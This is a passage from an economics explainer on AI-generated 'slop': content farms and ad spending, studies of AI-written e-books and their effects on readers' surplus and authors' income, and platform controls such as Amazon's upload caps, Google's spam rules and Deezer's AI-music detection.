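Some publishers can ignore these calculations because a political sponsor covers their costs. NewsGuard has linked 358 AI content farms, about 12% of its March total, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Such a site can be worth running even if it loses money on every article. Cheaper text lets the sponsor publish more on the same budget, and cutting off advertising wouldn't necessarily stop it.

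### Why advertisers pay without knowing it

An advertiser in an automated auction is usually paying to reach a certain kind of person, such as someone who has been looking at running shoes. The ad follows that person from site to site, so the advertiser may never have heard of the sites where it appears. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship. NewsGuard reports that ads for Expedia, AT&T, Skechers and other companies appeared with the story.

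Advertisers buy space on too many sites to check each one by hand. In a study of 21 large companies, ANA (2023) found that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, although a few hundred could have reached a high percentage of the intended audience. Lists of sites to avoid go out of date as operators open new sites. Some operators choose addresses that look familiar, such as espn24.co.uk, which belonged to a network of more than 200 mostly AI-generated sites that DoubleVerify uncovered in 2025.

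Advertisers also tend to judge a campaign by how cheap its impressions are. In the second quarter of 2026, the weaker half of ANA's participants paid $6.55 per thousand impressions and the stronger half $7.90, according to Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). But once ANA counted only ads that met its quality standards, the weaker half was paying $13.80 and the stronger half $11.94. A manager who looked only at the first pair of prices would think the weaker half had done better. (In the first quarter the weaker half paid more on both measures, so bargain-hunting can't explain all of the waste.)

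Two findings from June 2023 made the problem widely known. ANA reported that made-for-advertising sites accounted for 21% of the impressions in its study and 15% of the spending. Fifteen percent of the whole $88 billion market is about $13 billion a year, the figure given in MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*. A week later, Brewster and colleagues, writing for NewsGuard, reported 393 ads from 141 major brands on 55 AI-written sites. Google served 356 of them, although its rules barred ads from pages of "spammy automatically-generated content".

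ANA's data ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, so people or older software must have written nearly all of the material it covered. NewsGuard's analysts recorded the ads they happened to see and had no data on how much anyone paid. Together, the two findings show that advertisers were already spending heavily on worthless pages and that machine-written sites had begun to attract ads, but not that AI content farms were earning $13 billion.

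The current figures are much lower. Made-for-advertising sites took 0.4% to 0.6% of spending in ANA's benchmark during 2025 and 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, when the association named AI slop as a growing part of the category. The number of companies supplying data rose from 35 to 66 that quarter, so some of the increase may come from new companies that spend a larger share on these sites. The 1.1% amounted to about $1.8 million, and the same share of an $88 billion market would be just under $1 billion a year. The true figure could well be higher, because the benchmark's members are probably unusually careful and some AI content farms carry too few ads to count as made-for-advertising sites.

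### A model of the incentive

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, turn this kind of arithmetic into a model of a whole market. They imagine one platform, many producers who can make either high-quality or low-quality content, and consumers who can't easily tell the two apart. A producer's profit on one item is:

profit = (1 − θ)ργ − c

Here θ is the share of revenue that the platform keeps, ρ is the average advertising revenue per unit of exposure, γ is how much exposure the platform gives that type of content, and c is the cost of making the item. In their simulation θ is 0.25 and ρ is 4, so an item with an exposure of 1 earns (1 − 0.25) × 4 × 1 = 3 and is worth making if it costs less than that.

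The cost depends on the price of AI (r), the wage of skilled workers (w), and how easily a producer can replace one with the other. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, producers raise their ratio of AI to labour by σ%. If σ is above 1, AI replaces workers readily enough that its share of the cost grows as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, the work still needs people, and the share shrinks. The full cost formula is:

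c = (1/A) × [δ^σ × r^(1−σ) + (1 − δ)^σ × w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

A is the producer's productivity, and δ sets how much the work initially relies on AI. The key assumption is that σ is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content. Under this assumption, AI can write filler almost unaided but can only assist a skilled reporter. With the simulation's values, halving the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by 46% and that of high-quality content by 16%.

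Zhang and Zhang derive three market failures, the first of which concerns producers. A false health article can mislead its readers and make people trust other health articles less. Publishers don't pay for either harm, so they produce more such articles than they would if they had to.

Platforms have a similar problem. They earn θρ on each unit of exposure whether or not the content is any good, and they have to pay for moderation. A platform may therefore remove less and promote more low-quality content than would be best for society. (The producer's profit formula contains no term for removal, so getting caught costs producers nothing in this model. Multiplying their revenue by the chance of escaping moderation would correct that.)

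The third failure is that readers check stories too little, because each reader does all the work of their own checking but gets only part of the benefit. Someone who spends ten minutes checking a story also helps other people, since widespread checking makes it easier to tell good content from bad.

They derive a paradox from these failures, in which cheaper AI increases the supply of low-quality content and leaves people worse off. In the simulation, low-quality content took 95% of attention when the price of AI was 0.6 and 57% when it was 1.4. The evidence that people end up worse off is much weaker, because the correlation between the price of AI and well-being was only 0.167. The simulation also can't test the key assumption, which is built into it, and they chose the values of σ rather than estimating them from data.

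The table applies the cost formula with the simulation's values, a wage of 8 and equal productivity for both kinds of content. The last column drops the assumption by raising σ for high-quality content from 0.75 to 1.5, the same value as for low-quality content, so that AI substitutes for skilled work too.

| Price of AI | Cost of low-quality content | Cost of high-quality content if AI assists skilled workers | Cost of high-quality content if AI replaces skilled workers |
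|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 7.82 | 6.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 6.56 | 4.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.71 | 1.42 |

With revenue of 3 an item, low-quality content pays in every row. High-quality content pays only in the bottom right corner, where AI is very cheap and can do the skilled work. If AI only assists, the cost is still about 2.20 even when the AI is free, because people have to do their part. The cost falls towards zero only if AI can replace them.

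The pessimistic result depends a good deal on the assumption. If AI substitutes for skilled work, falling AI prices eventually make good content profitable as well, and may improve the mix. Low-quality content would still be cheaper and get the larger percentage saving. Halving the price of AI would cut the cost of low-quality content by 46% and that of high-quality content by 33%, because the simulation also assumes that low-quality content relies more on AI from the start. This favours low-quality content even when σ is the same for both. The three market failures would also remain, since none of them depends on σ.

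The model also treats advertising revenue per unit of exposure as fixed, which is reasonable for one publisher but not for all of them together. An article that costs 2 cents and earns 10 attracts competitors. If total output grows fivefold while the audience stays the same size, average revenue per article falls to 2 cents and the profit disappears. *After One-Click Video* simulated a free video platform and found that recommendations stopped picking out good videos once AI had multiplied output by more than three to five times. Users and advertising revenue then declined. The simulation's rules for how users and revenue respond are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but bulk publishers can produce enough to reduce their own profits.

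## How to tell what extra content does to a market

Extra titles help readers if some of them are good and readers can find them. They do harm if they make better work harder to find or cut the income that pays for it. Both can happen at once, so researchers have to measure what readers gain separately from what authors earn.

Economists measure the gain to readers as consumer surplus, the most someone would pay for a thing minus its price. Someone who would have paid $6 for a $5 novel gets a surplus of $1. The total surplus can be far larger than the seller's income. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimate that Americans got $97 billion of surplus from generative AI tools in 2024, while four of the main companies selling them took in about $7 billion in the US.

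Extra content can harm a market in two ways. Congestion is when extra works make it harder for people to find the ones they would like. Dilution is when publishers add works faster than demand grows, so each work earns less and gets less attention on average.

Extra content can benefit readers while reducing authors' income. Suppose a reader plans to buy a $5 novel that they value at $6, which would give them a surplus of $1. Then an AI-written novel appears at $2.50, and the reader would pay up to $4 for it. Buying the AI-written novel instead raises their surplus to $1.50, a gain of 50 cents, but the author of the $5 novel loses a royalty of about $3.50.

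E-books are the best-measured case because Amazon alone sells more than two-thirds of them worldwide. Anyone can look up a title's release date, category, price, number of ratings and sales rank there, and can usually run its free preview through an AI detector. Nothing comparable exists for news articles, which are spread over thousands of sites that mostly don't publish their traffic figures.

### What readers got from AI books

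In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language e-books. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to more than 300,000 by late 2025. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022 and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but slightly fewer books on education. The surge doesn't appear in older statistics such as US copyright registrations for literary works, which barely changed between 2020 and 2024 because many self-publishers never register.

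The two economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram's detector, and another 9,120 to follow particular authors. They counted a book as AI if the detector found any machine text in the preview. AI books made up almost none of the releases before 2023, 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The release counts support these figures, since the share in 2025 would have been 58% if every release above the 2022 level had been an AI book. Without the detected AI books, there were about 1.5 million human-written releases in 2025, compared with 1.3 million in 2022, so AI books account for about nine-tenths of the growth.

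Readers used the AI books much less. Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings, which track sales moderately well, because they had no sales figures for these books. They then estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release. The AI books typically had 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. They also had worse sales ranks and lower star ratings. In an extreme case, the January 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper describes an author with 456 titles in the data and 37 ratings in total.

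Among 2025 releases by the authors studied, AI books had 78% fewer ratings than human-written ones, but only 29% fewer when the comparison was between books by the same author. Most of the gap therefore comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of the new books by authors who were already active. Among the established authors, the more successful ones used AI less.

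A lower average doesn't necessarily make readers worse off, because they can choose which books to read. If a category grows from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000, the book at the 90th percentile goes from being the 100th best to the 300th best. Readers benefit if the new 300th-best book is better than the old one, even if the average falls sharply. Reimers and Waldfogel found roughly this pattern. Usage fell at any given percentile but rose at any given rank, except among the top 200 releases in each category and month, where they found no clear change. AI seems to have added a fair number of modestly popular books but no extra hits.

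It also didn't drive established authors out of publishing. In eight subcategories where the economists collected every book, authors who had debuted between 2010 and 2022 released more books from 2024 onwards than before, after allowing for how long they had been publishing. Some of those extra books contain AI text, but these authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable, according to the current version of the paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. Neither version measures what the books earned.

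### How the estimated gain shrank

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate readers' benefit from usage data with a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products. Each reader in the model picks the book that suits them best, or no book. A book's appeal has an average part, which the economists infer from how many people used it, and a personal part that varies at random between readers. The economists then remove the AI books, let the readers choose again from what is left, and calculate how much surplus is lost.

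How much readers lose when a book is deleted depends on how easily another book can replace it. They lose a lot if most of them would otherwise have read nothing, but nothing if they would have been just as happy with another book. Under the economists' preferred assumption, AI books raised the surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Under the alternatives they tried, the 2025 increase was between 3.2% and 9.8%.

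The 7.2% also reveals how much people used the AI books. When most people choose no book at all, the model's formula reduces to approximately:

surplus with AI books / surplus without them = (1 / (1 − AI share of usage))^(1 − s)

The parameter s runs from 0 (books don't replace one another) to 1 (books are interchangeable), and its preferred value is 0.443. At that value, a ratio of 1.072 implies that AI books received about 12% of the usage of 2025 releases, although they made up 53% of the titles.

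This calculation can't show that AI books harm readers. In the model, choosing the best of three million new books is as easy as choosing the best of one million. The model also keeps the human-written books the same when the AI books are removed, and it counts readers who felt cheated as having benefited. The 7.2% estimates what readers would lose if AI books vanished and nothing else changed. It covers only the surplus from that year's new releases, so the loss would be a smaller share of the surplus from all books on sale.

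Much higher figures still circulate. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel projected that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. They hadn't yet used a detector, so they compared a world in which every book came from the 2020–2022 releases with one in which every book came from the 2023–2025 releases. With equal numbers of books, the later world had 13% less surplus, but the larger number of books more than made up for this. They attributed every difference between the two periods to AI, and the top of their range assumed releases would stay at triple their old level. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary published on 1 May, gave much smaller gains from the same comparison without explaining the change.

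| Version | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2023–2025 releases against 2020–2022 releases | +21% with actual numbers, +53% if releases triple |
| NBER summary, 1 May 2026 | The same | About +5% with actual numbers, about +10% if releases triple |
| May 2026 revision | One year's releases with and without AI books | +7.2% for 2025 |
| Current version | AI books' contribution | "only modestly" higher, with no percentage in the abstract |

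The January projection is out of date. The 7.2% figure is more useful because it isolates AI books, but it is only a rough estimate, and the current abstract no longer includes it.

### What happened to authors' income

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same shop from the authors' side in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They matched 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy, all released between January 2023 and March 2026, to daily sales records from a large publisher. They left out titles that had hardly sold. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram's detector and called AI text substantial if the detector flagged more than a quarter of the passages. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

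| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures average over a period in which AI books were gaining market share. Books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of copies sold in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the period, they made up 31% of the newcomers to the sample's top 25 in each genre. Eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's share. Of the 385 authors who kept releasing such books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output.

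The sample's best-known result concerns dilution. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. (Fortune's account, Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, calls this lower revenue "per book sold", but copies sold grew only 7.3-fold, so revenue per copy actually rose.)

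This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. If 100 novels came out every quarter, and each earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one, then 100 novels would earn $10,000 in the first quarter and 1,300 would earn $34,000 in the thirteenth. The number of novels selling would grow 13-fold and revenue only 3.4-fold, even though AI played no part and each new novel earned as much as before.

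Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only what each book earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Revenue per book rose in 2024, but by 2025 it was below its 2023 level in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it was below its 2023 level in seven of the eight. Low-earning AI books can't have lowered this second average, which excludes them. If anything, it should have risen over time, since Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were the most likely to switch to AI.

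The study is still observational. Nobody chose at random which genres would get AI books, so something else may have cut revenue in the genres where AI spread most. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, which AI reached latest and least, and where revenue per book with no AI text rose 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a general slump in the market, but with only eight genres, a rise in fantasy's popularity would produce the same pattern.

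Two other results point the same way but are also hard to interpret. Where AI books made up the smallest share of the catalogue, books with no AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places, compared with 63% where AI books were most common. Some of that drop is inevitable because AI books made up more of the catalogue. Books with no AI text also had a smaller sales lead in genres where more titles were in Amazon's reading subscription. A shared pool could produce this pattern, but the sales records don't separate subscription reading from ordinary purchases.

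Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book might no longer appear among the related titles Amazon shows shoppers. That would be congestion as well as dilution. The researchers couldn't test this because they had sales ranks but no record of what Amazon displayed.

The size of the effect also matters in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case over books used to train an LLM, the judge wrote that market dilution could decide whether such training is lawful, but found no evidence of dilution in that case. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their results partly to supply such evidence. They also found that the top-earning AI books shared more rare phrases with existing books than top-earning human-written novels did. The AI books may therefore be closer substitutes for what readers already buy. But shared phrases are a crude sign of substitution, and they don't show that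 an LLM copied any particular book.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies mostly measure different things. A novelist who used to publish two books a year and earn $1,000 from each might now publish three and earn $700 from each. Reimers and Waldfogel would record a 50% rise in the author's output, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would record a 30% fall in revenue per book. The author would earn $2,100 instead of $2,000, for a good deal more work.

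The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled e-books of every kind, including the many that nobody reads, while Chakrabarty and colleagues kept only genre novels with some sales. Both sets of results still imply that AI books attract about an eighth of demand, which is enough to matter to other authors but not to greatly change what readers get.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that usage of human-written books stayed roughly constant, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such books earned less. These findings may differ because genre fiction fared worse than other categories. The ratings may also be too crude to detect a recent fall, because the six-year estimate for a book from late 2025 rests on a few months of data. Until someone compares sales of the same human-written books using both methods, the evidence that AI has cut authors' income is suggestive but not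 conclusive.

The evidence is stronger for images. Samuel Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared an online image marketplace before and after AI-generated work arrived, using a comparison group to separate the effect of AI from other trends. AI images crowded out the production of other images, but the quality and variety of what people bought went up. Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that total sales also rose. Books may have held up better because many readers follow particular authors, whereas someone who needs a picture of a handshake rarely cares who made it.

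### What better AI might change

Whether the harm lasts may depend on how good AI becomes. Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu built an economic model of a content platform and varied the quality of its AI tools, as described in the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both*. In their model, when the tools are of medium quality, novices flood the platform with barely acceptable work, which crowds the recommendations and hurts both audiences and professionals.

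On a hypothetical platform with 100 professional videos and 100 amateur ones, a viewer who tries five at random before giving up has a 97% chance of finding at least one professional video. Adding 800 AI videos lowers that chance to 41%. If the platform labels the AI videos so that viewers can skip them, the chance returns to 97%. Real recommendation software does better than random choice. It can bury gibberish, but passable videos get enough clicks to stay in circulation, which is presumably why middling work is such a problem.

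Zou and his co-authors conclude that viewers and professionals could both end up better off as AI tools improve, because viewers who miss the professional videos still find something worth watching and professionals can use AI to improve their own work. Book data offer some support for the idea that better tools give audiences more worthwhile content. Among the authors whom Reimers and Waldfogel followed, AI books had 89% fewer ratings than human-written books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. The gap narrowed partly because the same author's AI books were doing slightly better.

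The second half is less certain, because professionals may use better tools to save time instead. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI helped professional illustrators make quick early progress but reduced what they gained from further effort. A significant number stopped early and accepted a worse final picture.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, are more pessimistic about professionals. In their model, AI can produce work cheaply up to a fixed quality ceiling, and only people working without AI can exceed it. The cost of human work rises with the square of its quality. The least skilled people leave the market, those in the middle use AI, and only the most skilled keep working without it.

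To see why the middle of the market empties, suppose AI can make work of quality 5 for $1, and competition pushes its price down to $1. Human work costs the square of its quality, so quality 6 costs $36 and quality 10 costs $100. The customer who values quality most will pay $20 for each extra point. That customer would pay up to $21 for quality 6, which is less than it costs, and up to $101 for quality 10, which just covers its cost. Nobody can profitably sell human work of quality between 5 and 9. Before AI, the same customer would have paid up to $120 for quality 6, well above its $36 cost.

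The model also subtracts a congestion cost from every customer's benefit, even if they buy only human work:

benefit = value of the work − price − β × ln(1 + η × amount of AI content)

β is how much the clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. If β is low, more AI always leaves society better off. If it is high, the gains from cheaper content eventually give way to losses. Zhang and Zhang choose values of β for illustration, so the model shows that the strength of congestion matters without showing how strong it is.

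The book data so far show no sign of a hollow middle. Reimers and Waldfogel found about as many human-written books at each level of usage in 2025 as in 2022, with AI books added mostly at the lower levels. The model may also fit books poorly, because it charges the full cost of human work to a single sale, whereas a novelist writes a book once and can sell it thousands of times. The model's most questionable assumption is that professionals must choose between using AI and exceeding its quality. The model by Zou and his co-authors lets them do both, which largely explains why the two models disagree about professionals' future.

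### What carries over to news

Congestion and dilution apply fairly well to news, because articles compete for places in search results and feeds much as novels do in Amazon's rankings.

The evidence that readers benefit from extra books doesn't apply well to news. Usage is a reasonable guide to a novel's value because people who finish it know whether they enjoyed it, but readers may be satisfied with a false report about a council contract. Consumer surplus also omits the benefits of a true report to local taxpayers who never read it.

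Producing more content also helps less in news than in fiction. Nobody can tell in advance which novels will be popular, so more attempts produce more successes. But a thousand retellings of the council story contain no more facts than the original. Those retellings also depend on the original, whereas AI novels can keep appearing even if a particular novelist gives up.

Loss of income is more dangerous for the same reason. Many people write novels with little hope of making money, so output can stay steady for years while earnings fall, but a newsroom has to pay its reporters every month. The council story in the earlier example cost $3,000. If each reader brings in 4 cents, 100,000 readers bring in $4,000 and the paper makes a $1,000 profit. If retellings take 30% of those readers, the paper gets $2,800 and loses $200, so a publisher who expected that would not assign the reporter.

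## How platforms and advertisers can limit mass-produced content

Bulk publishers depend on platforms for an audience and on advertisers for much of their money, so either group could make a lot of mass-produced content unprofitable. Whether they do depends partly on what it would cost them.

Platforms earn money from low-quality content and have to pay for moderation. Suppose a video platform earns $3 a month from each of its 10 million users, and $1 million of its monthly revenue comes from machine-made filler. If it removed the filler, people would mostly watch other videos, so it would lose only $200,000 a month. Finding the filler would cost another $100,000. To recover that $300,000, removal would have to stop at least 100,000 people, or 1% of users, from leaving. If every user would pay 10 cents a month to be rid of the filler, removing it is worth $1 million a month to them, but the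 platform will still leave it up unless enough of them are ready to quit.

People abandon feeds that show only AI video. OpenAI's Sora app, which had such a feed, peaked at around a million users and then fell below 500,000 while costing about $1 million a day, according to Weedon and colleagues. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. But similar videos seem to do well when platforms mix them with human-made ones, so platforms with mixed feeds may lose few users.

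Some platforms also promote their own AI tools. YouTube has built Google's video generator into its short-video service, and Meta has launched a feed of AI-generated content. Li and Banks report that a Facebook vice president has said the company treats AI slop the same as human-made content. By contrast, Pinterest has introduced tools for filtering out AI slop.

The controls affect different parts of a producer's profit. The table compares the article from the earlier example, which costs 2 cents and earns 10 cents on average, with a carefully made article that costs $30 and earns $40.

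| Control | What it changes | When the 2-cent article stops paying | When the $30 article stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload fee | Cost per item | Fee of 8 cents | Fee of $10 |
| Lower ranking, or a label that puts people off | Views | 80% fewer views | 25% fewer views |
| Exclusion from payment | Chance of getting paid | 80% chance of exclusion | 25% chance of exclusion |
| Advertisers' exclusion lists | Revenue per view | 80% less revenue | 25% less revenue |

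Articles that are cheap to produce can stay profitable after losing a much larger share of their revenue. If a platform mistakenly cut the views of both articles by 30%, the careful publisher would lose money while the bulk publisher would still make a profit. Controls that reduce revenue therefore have to target mass-produced articles accurately. An upload fee needs less accurate targeting, because 10 cents per article would wipe out the bulk publisher's profit and barely affect the careful publisher's.

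### Limits and fees on uploading

A cap on uploads reduces the number of items but not the profit on each one. In 2023, Amazon lowered the limit on Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day, although it said it had not yet "seen a spike in our publishing numbers", according to Publishers Weekly. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports that Amazon cut the limit to two titles per format per week in September 2026, which lowers the maximum for an account from 1,095 e-books a year to 104.

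Reimers and Waldfogel quote a service that promises authors a finished book in under 30 minutes. At 30 minutes per book, a person could produce 80 books in a 40-hour week, but one account can now publish only two of them as e-books.

Producers can get around the cap by opening more accounts, though they would need about 11 to match the old limit. They can also publish fewer books that sell better. Under the new limit, a producer could still publish in four weeks the eight AI titles that earned $1.7 million under one author name. The cap will therefore probably reduce the number of unread books more than it reduces the money going to AI books. It is too recent to have affected the book counts described earlier.

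Few honest authors finish more than two books a week. The cap could delay a small press that is reissuing old titles, but Amazon KDP's *Create a Book* says that anyone who regularly creates large numbers of titles can ask for an exception. Losing an account is far worse than a delay. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes Amazon closing authors' accounts, removing all their books and withholding royalties, with a vague explanation or none. This can hurt an honest author more than a bulk publisher, because the author may have a whole career in one account while the publisher can spread its books over several.

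Magazines that read unsolicited stories for free are especially vulnerable to mass-produced submissions, because each one takes up an editor's time. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions in February 2023 after receiving large numbers of machine-written stories, and reopened the following month.

A reading fee would be less drastic than closing submissions. Suppose a magazine pays $500 for a story, and a machine-written one has a 1-in-10,000 chance of acceptance. Submitting it earns 5 cents on average, which is worthwhile if the story cost 2 cents to produce and submission is free, but not if the magazine charges $1. An experienced writer with a 1-in-50 chance can expect $10 and would still submit. A beginner with a 1-in-1,000 chance can expect only 50 cents, so the fee would also keep out some of the new writers the magazine wants to find.

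### Lower ranking

Google's main rule against bulk publishing bans "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The company introduced the rule in March 2024 to extend an older one about automatically generated content. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), the rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. Google therefore has to judge the pages' purpose, but it doesn't have to prove that an LLM wrote them, which would be difficult because detectors often make mistakes.

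Google's current policy prohibits bulk-publishing practices such as using AI to generate many pages that add nothing for users, scraping and translating other people's articles, and splitting the output across several sites to hide its scale. Other rules prohibit selling links and buying lapsed domains for their search ranking. Google enforces these rules with automated systems and human reviewers, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from search results.

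Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* reports that the changes had left 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by April 2024, compared with the 40% the company had expected. This is Google's own figure, it is more than two years old, and it covers human-written material too. If it meant 45% fewer views for every bulk publisher, the 2-cent article would still earn 5.5 cents. Google probably removes some sites almost entirely and misses others, and a publisher with many sites can survive on income from the ones it misses. French AI-generated news sites find large audiences through Google's Discover feed, which suggests that Google still misses many sites.

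Producers also adapt to a platform's ranking software. Weedon and colleagues describe groups that post large volumes of material just within the platform's rules, see what the software promotes, and then put their resources into that.

Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which can hurt honest publishers. A well-researched article may rank badly if the site is full of thin product pages. The operator of Listicler, the product-recommendation site that nearly vanished from Google's results, thought its recommendations were useful.

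### Exclusion from payment

A platform can leave content up but refuse to pay for it. By mid-2025, YouTube had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that were clearly mass-producing AI slop, according to Weedon and colleagues, and in early 2026 it announced plans to build on its anti-spam tools. They think this suggests that small changes to payment rules can alter creators' incentives without a ban on AI content. This inference is plausible, but it isn't based on a measured effect.

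By contrast, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that AI-generated content would define the next generation of social media. If Facebook ranks AI slop and pays its creators as it does for other content, an AI-generated video that draws a large audience can earn as much as any other. TikTok is expanding its automatic labels for AI content, but its reward scheme still pays mainly by views.

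Excluding a channel from payment harms hobbyists less than removing it, since they weren't expecting any money. But it can hurt people who earn a living from videos with AI narration or animation if a reviewer mistakes their work for mass production. Bulk producers can avoid the rule by adding a little human work to each video so that the channel no longer looks automated, or by moving to a platform that still pays. The rule also doesn't affect anyone who earns money elsewhere, such as from a political sponsor or by selling courses.

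### What Deezer did

Since January 2025, the streaming service Deezer has used software to check new tracks for the usually inaudible traces that AI music generators leave in the audio. Deezer keeps the tracks it flags out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, and since June 2025 it has labelled the albums they appear on. It also doesn't pay royalties on fraudulent plays of any track, whether AI-generated or human-made.

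By April 2026, Deezer had also stopped storing high-resolution copies of AI tracks, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). This saves Deezer money without costing the uploader anything. In July it said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months. In October, Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) announced that users would be able to remove AI music from their search results before the end of the year. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. They would need software to do this, because 97% of respondents failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song.

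Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they get few real listeners. AI music accounts for 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If AI music's share is 2% and 85% of its plays are fraudulent, then 200 of every 10,000 plays are of AI tracks, and only about 30 of those are genuine.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI tracks' small share of plays to their exclusion from recommendations. This is probably part of the reason, but Deezer hasn't compared the excluded tracks with similar ones it kept recommending. When Deezer introduced its labels in 2025, AI tracks made up 18% of uploads, or just over 20,000 a day, and 0.5% of plays. Since then, their share of plays has at least doubled, and their daily uploads have more than quadrupled.

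The controls have therefore protected Deezer's royalty pool, but they haven't stopped the mass uploading of AI music. Producers can send the same track to many streaming services at once, so one service's rules make little difference to whether the track is worth producing. Deezer also still pays royalties for genuine plays of AI music, and says any decision to remove such music or stop paying for it needs careful consideration.

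Detecting AI music doesn't solve the wider fraud problem either. In 2025, 8% of plays across Deezer's whole catalogue were fraudulent, or 800 in every 10,000. Even if AI tracks had made up 3% of plays, they would have accounted for at most 255 of those 800, so more than two-thirds of the fraudulent plays were of music that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated.

Deezer says its software wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. With roughly 90,000 human-made tracks arriving each day, that could mean up to nine mistakes a day, or about 3,300 a year, and each one could lose a musician their place in recommendations. Producers may be able to evade the software by using a generator it wasn't trained on, a weakness Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers had acknowledged. The company says its software has since improved at detecting music from such generators,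 but it also sells the software and so has a reason to present it well.

### Labels and the choice to admit using AI

Few platforms have an AI detector they trust enough to rely on, so many ask creators to declare their use of AI. Under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, authors must tell Amazon about text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to declare AI that helped them brainstorm or edit their own work. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived versions of the page and found that the AI rule hadn't changed since September 2023, although a trade article claimed that Amazon had tightened it. Amazon doesn't show the declarations to buyers.

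A public disclosure label reduces a producer's income only if people notice it and avoid the work. Weedon and colleagues point out that labels are easy to overlook, that platforms sometimes put them on real footage, and that creators can remove the hidden data behind them or cover a watermark with their own logo. They also cite research in which a label changed people's beliefs about who had written something but not how persuasive they found it, so labels may do little against propaganda.

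The economic model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* sets out when a creator gains by admitting AI use. Each creator can work without AI, use AI and admit it, or use AI and hide it. Their profits are:

without AI = 1 − r − c

AI, admitted = (1 − r)fv − δc

AI, hidden = (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

The platform keeps a share r of revenue. Human work has a quality of 1 and costs c to make, while AI work has a quality of v and costs δc. Viewers value labelled AI work at a fraction f of its quality, which varies between creators and might be low for a poet and high for someone who makes software tutorials. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability β. A creator who gets caught pays a penalty p, and the value viewers place on the work is multiplied by a further fraction k because they feel deceived.

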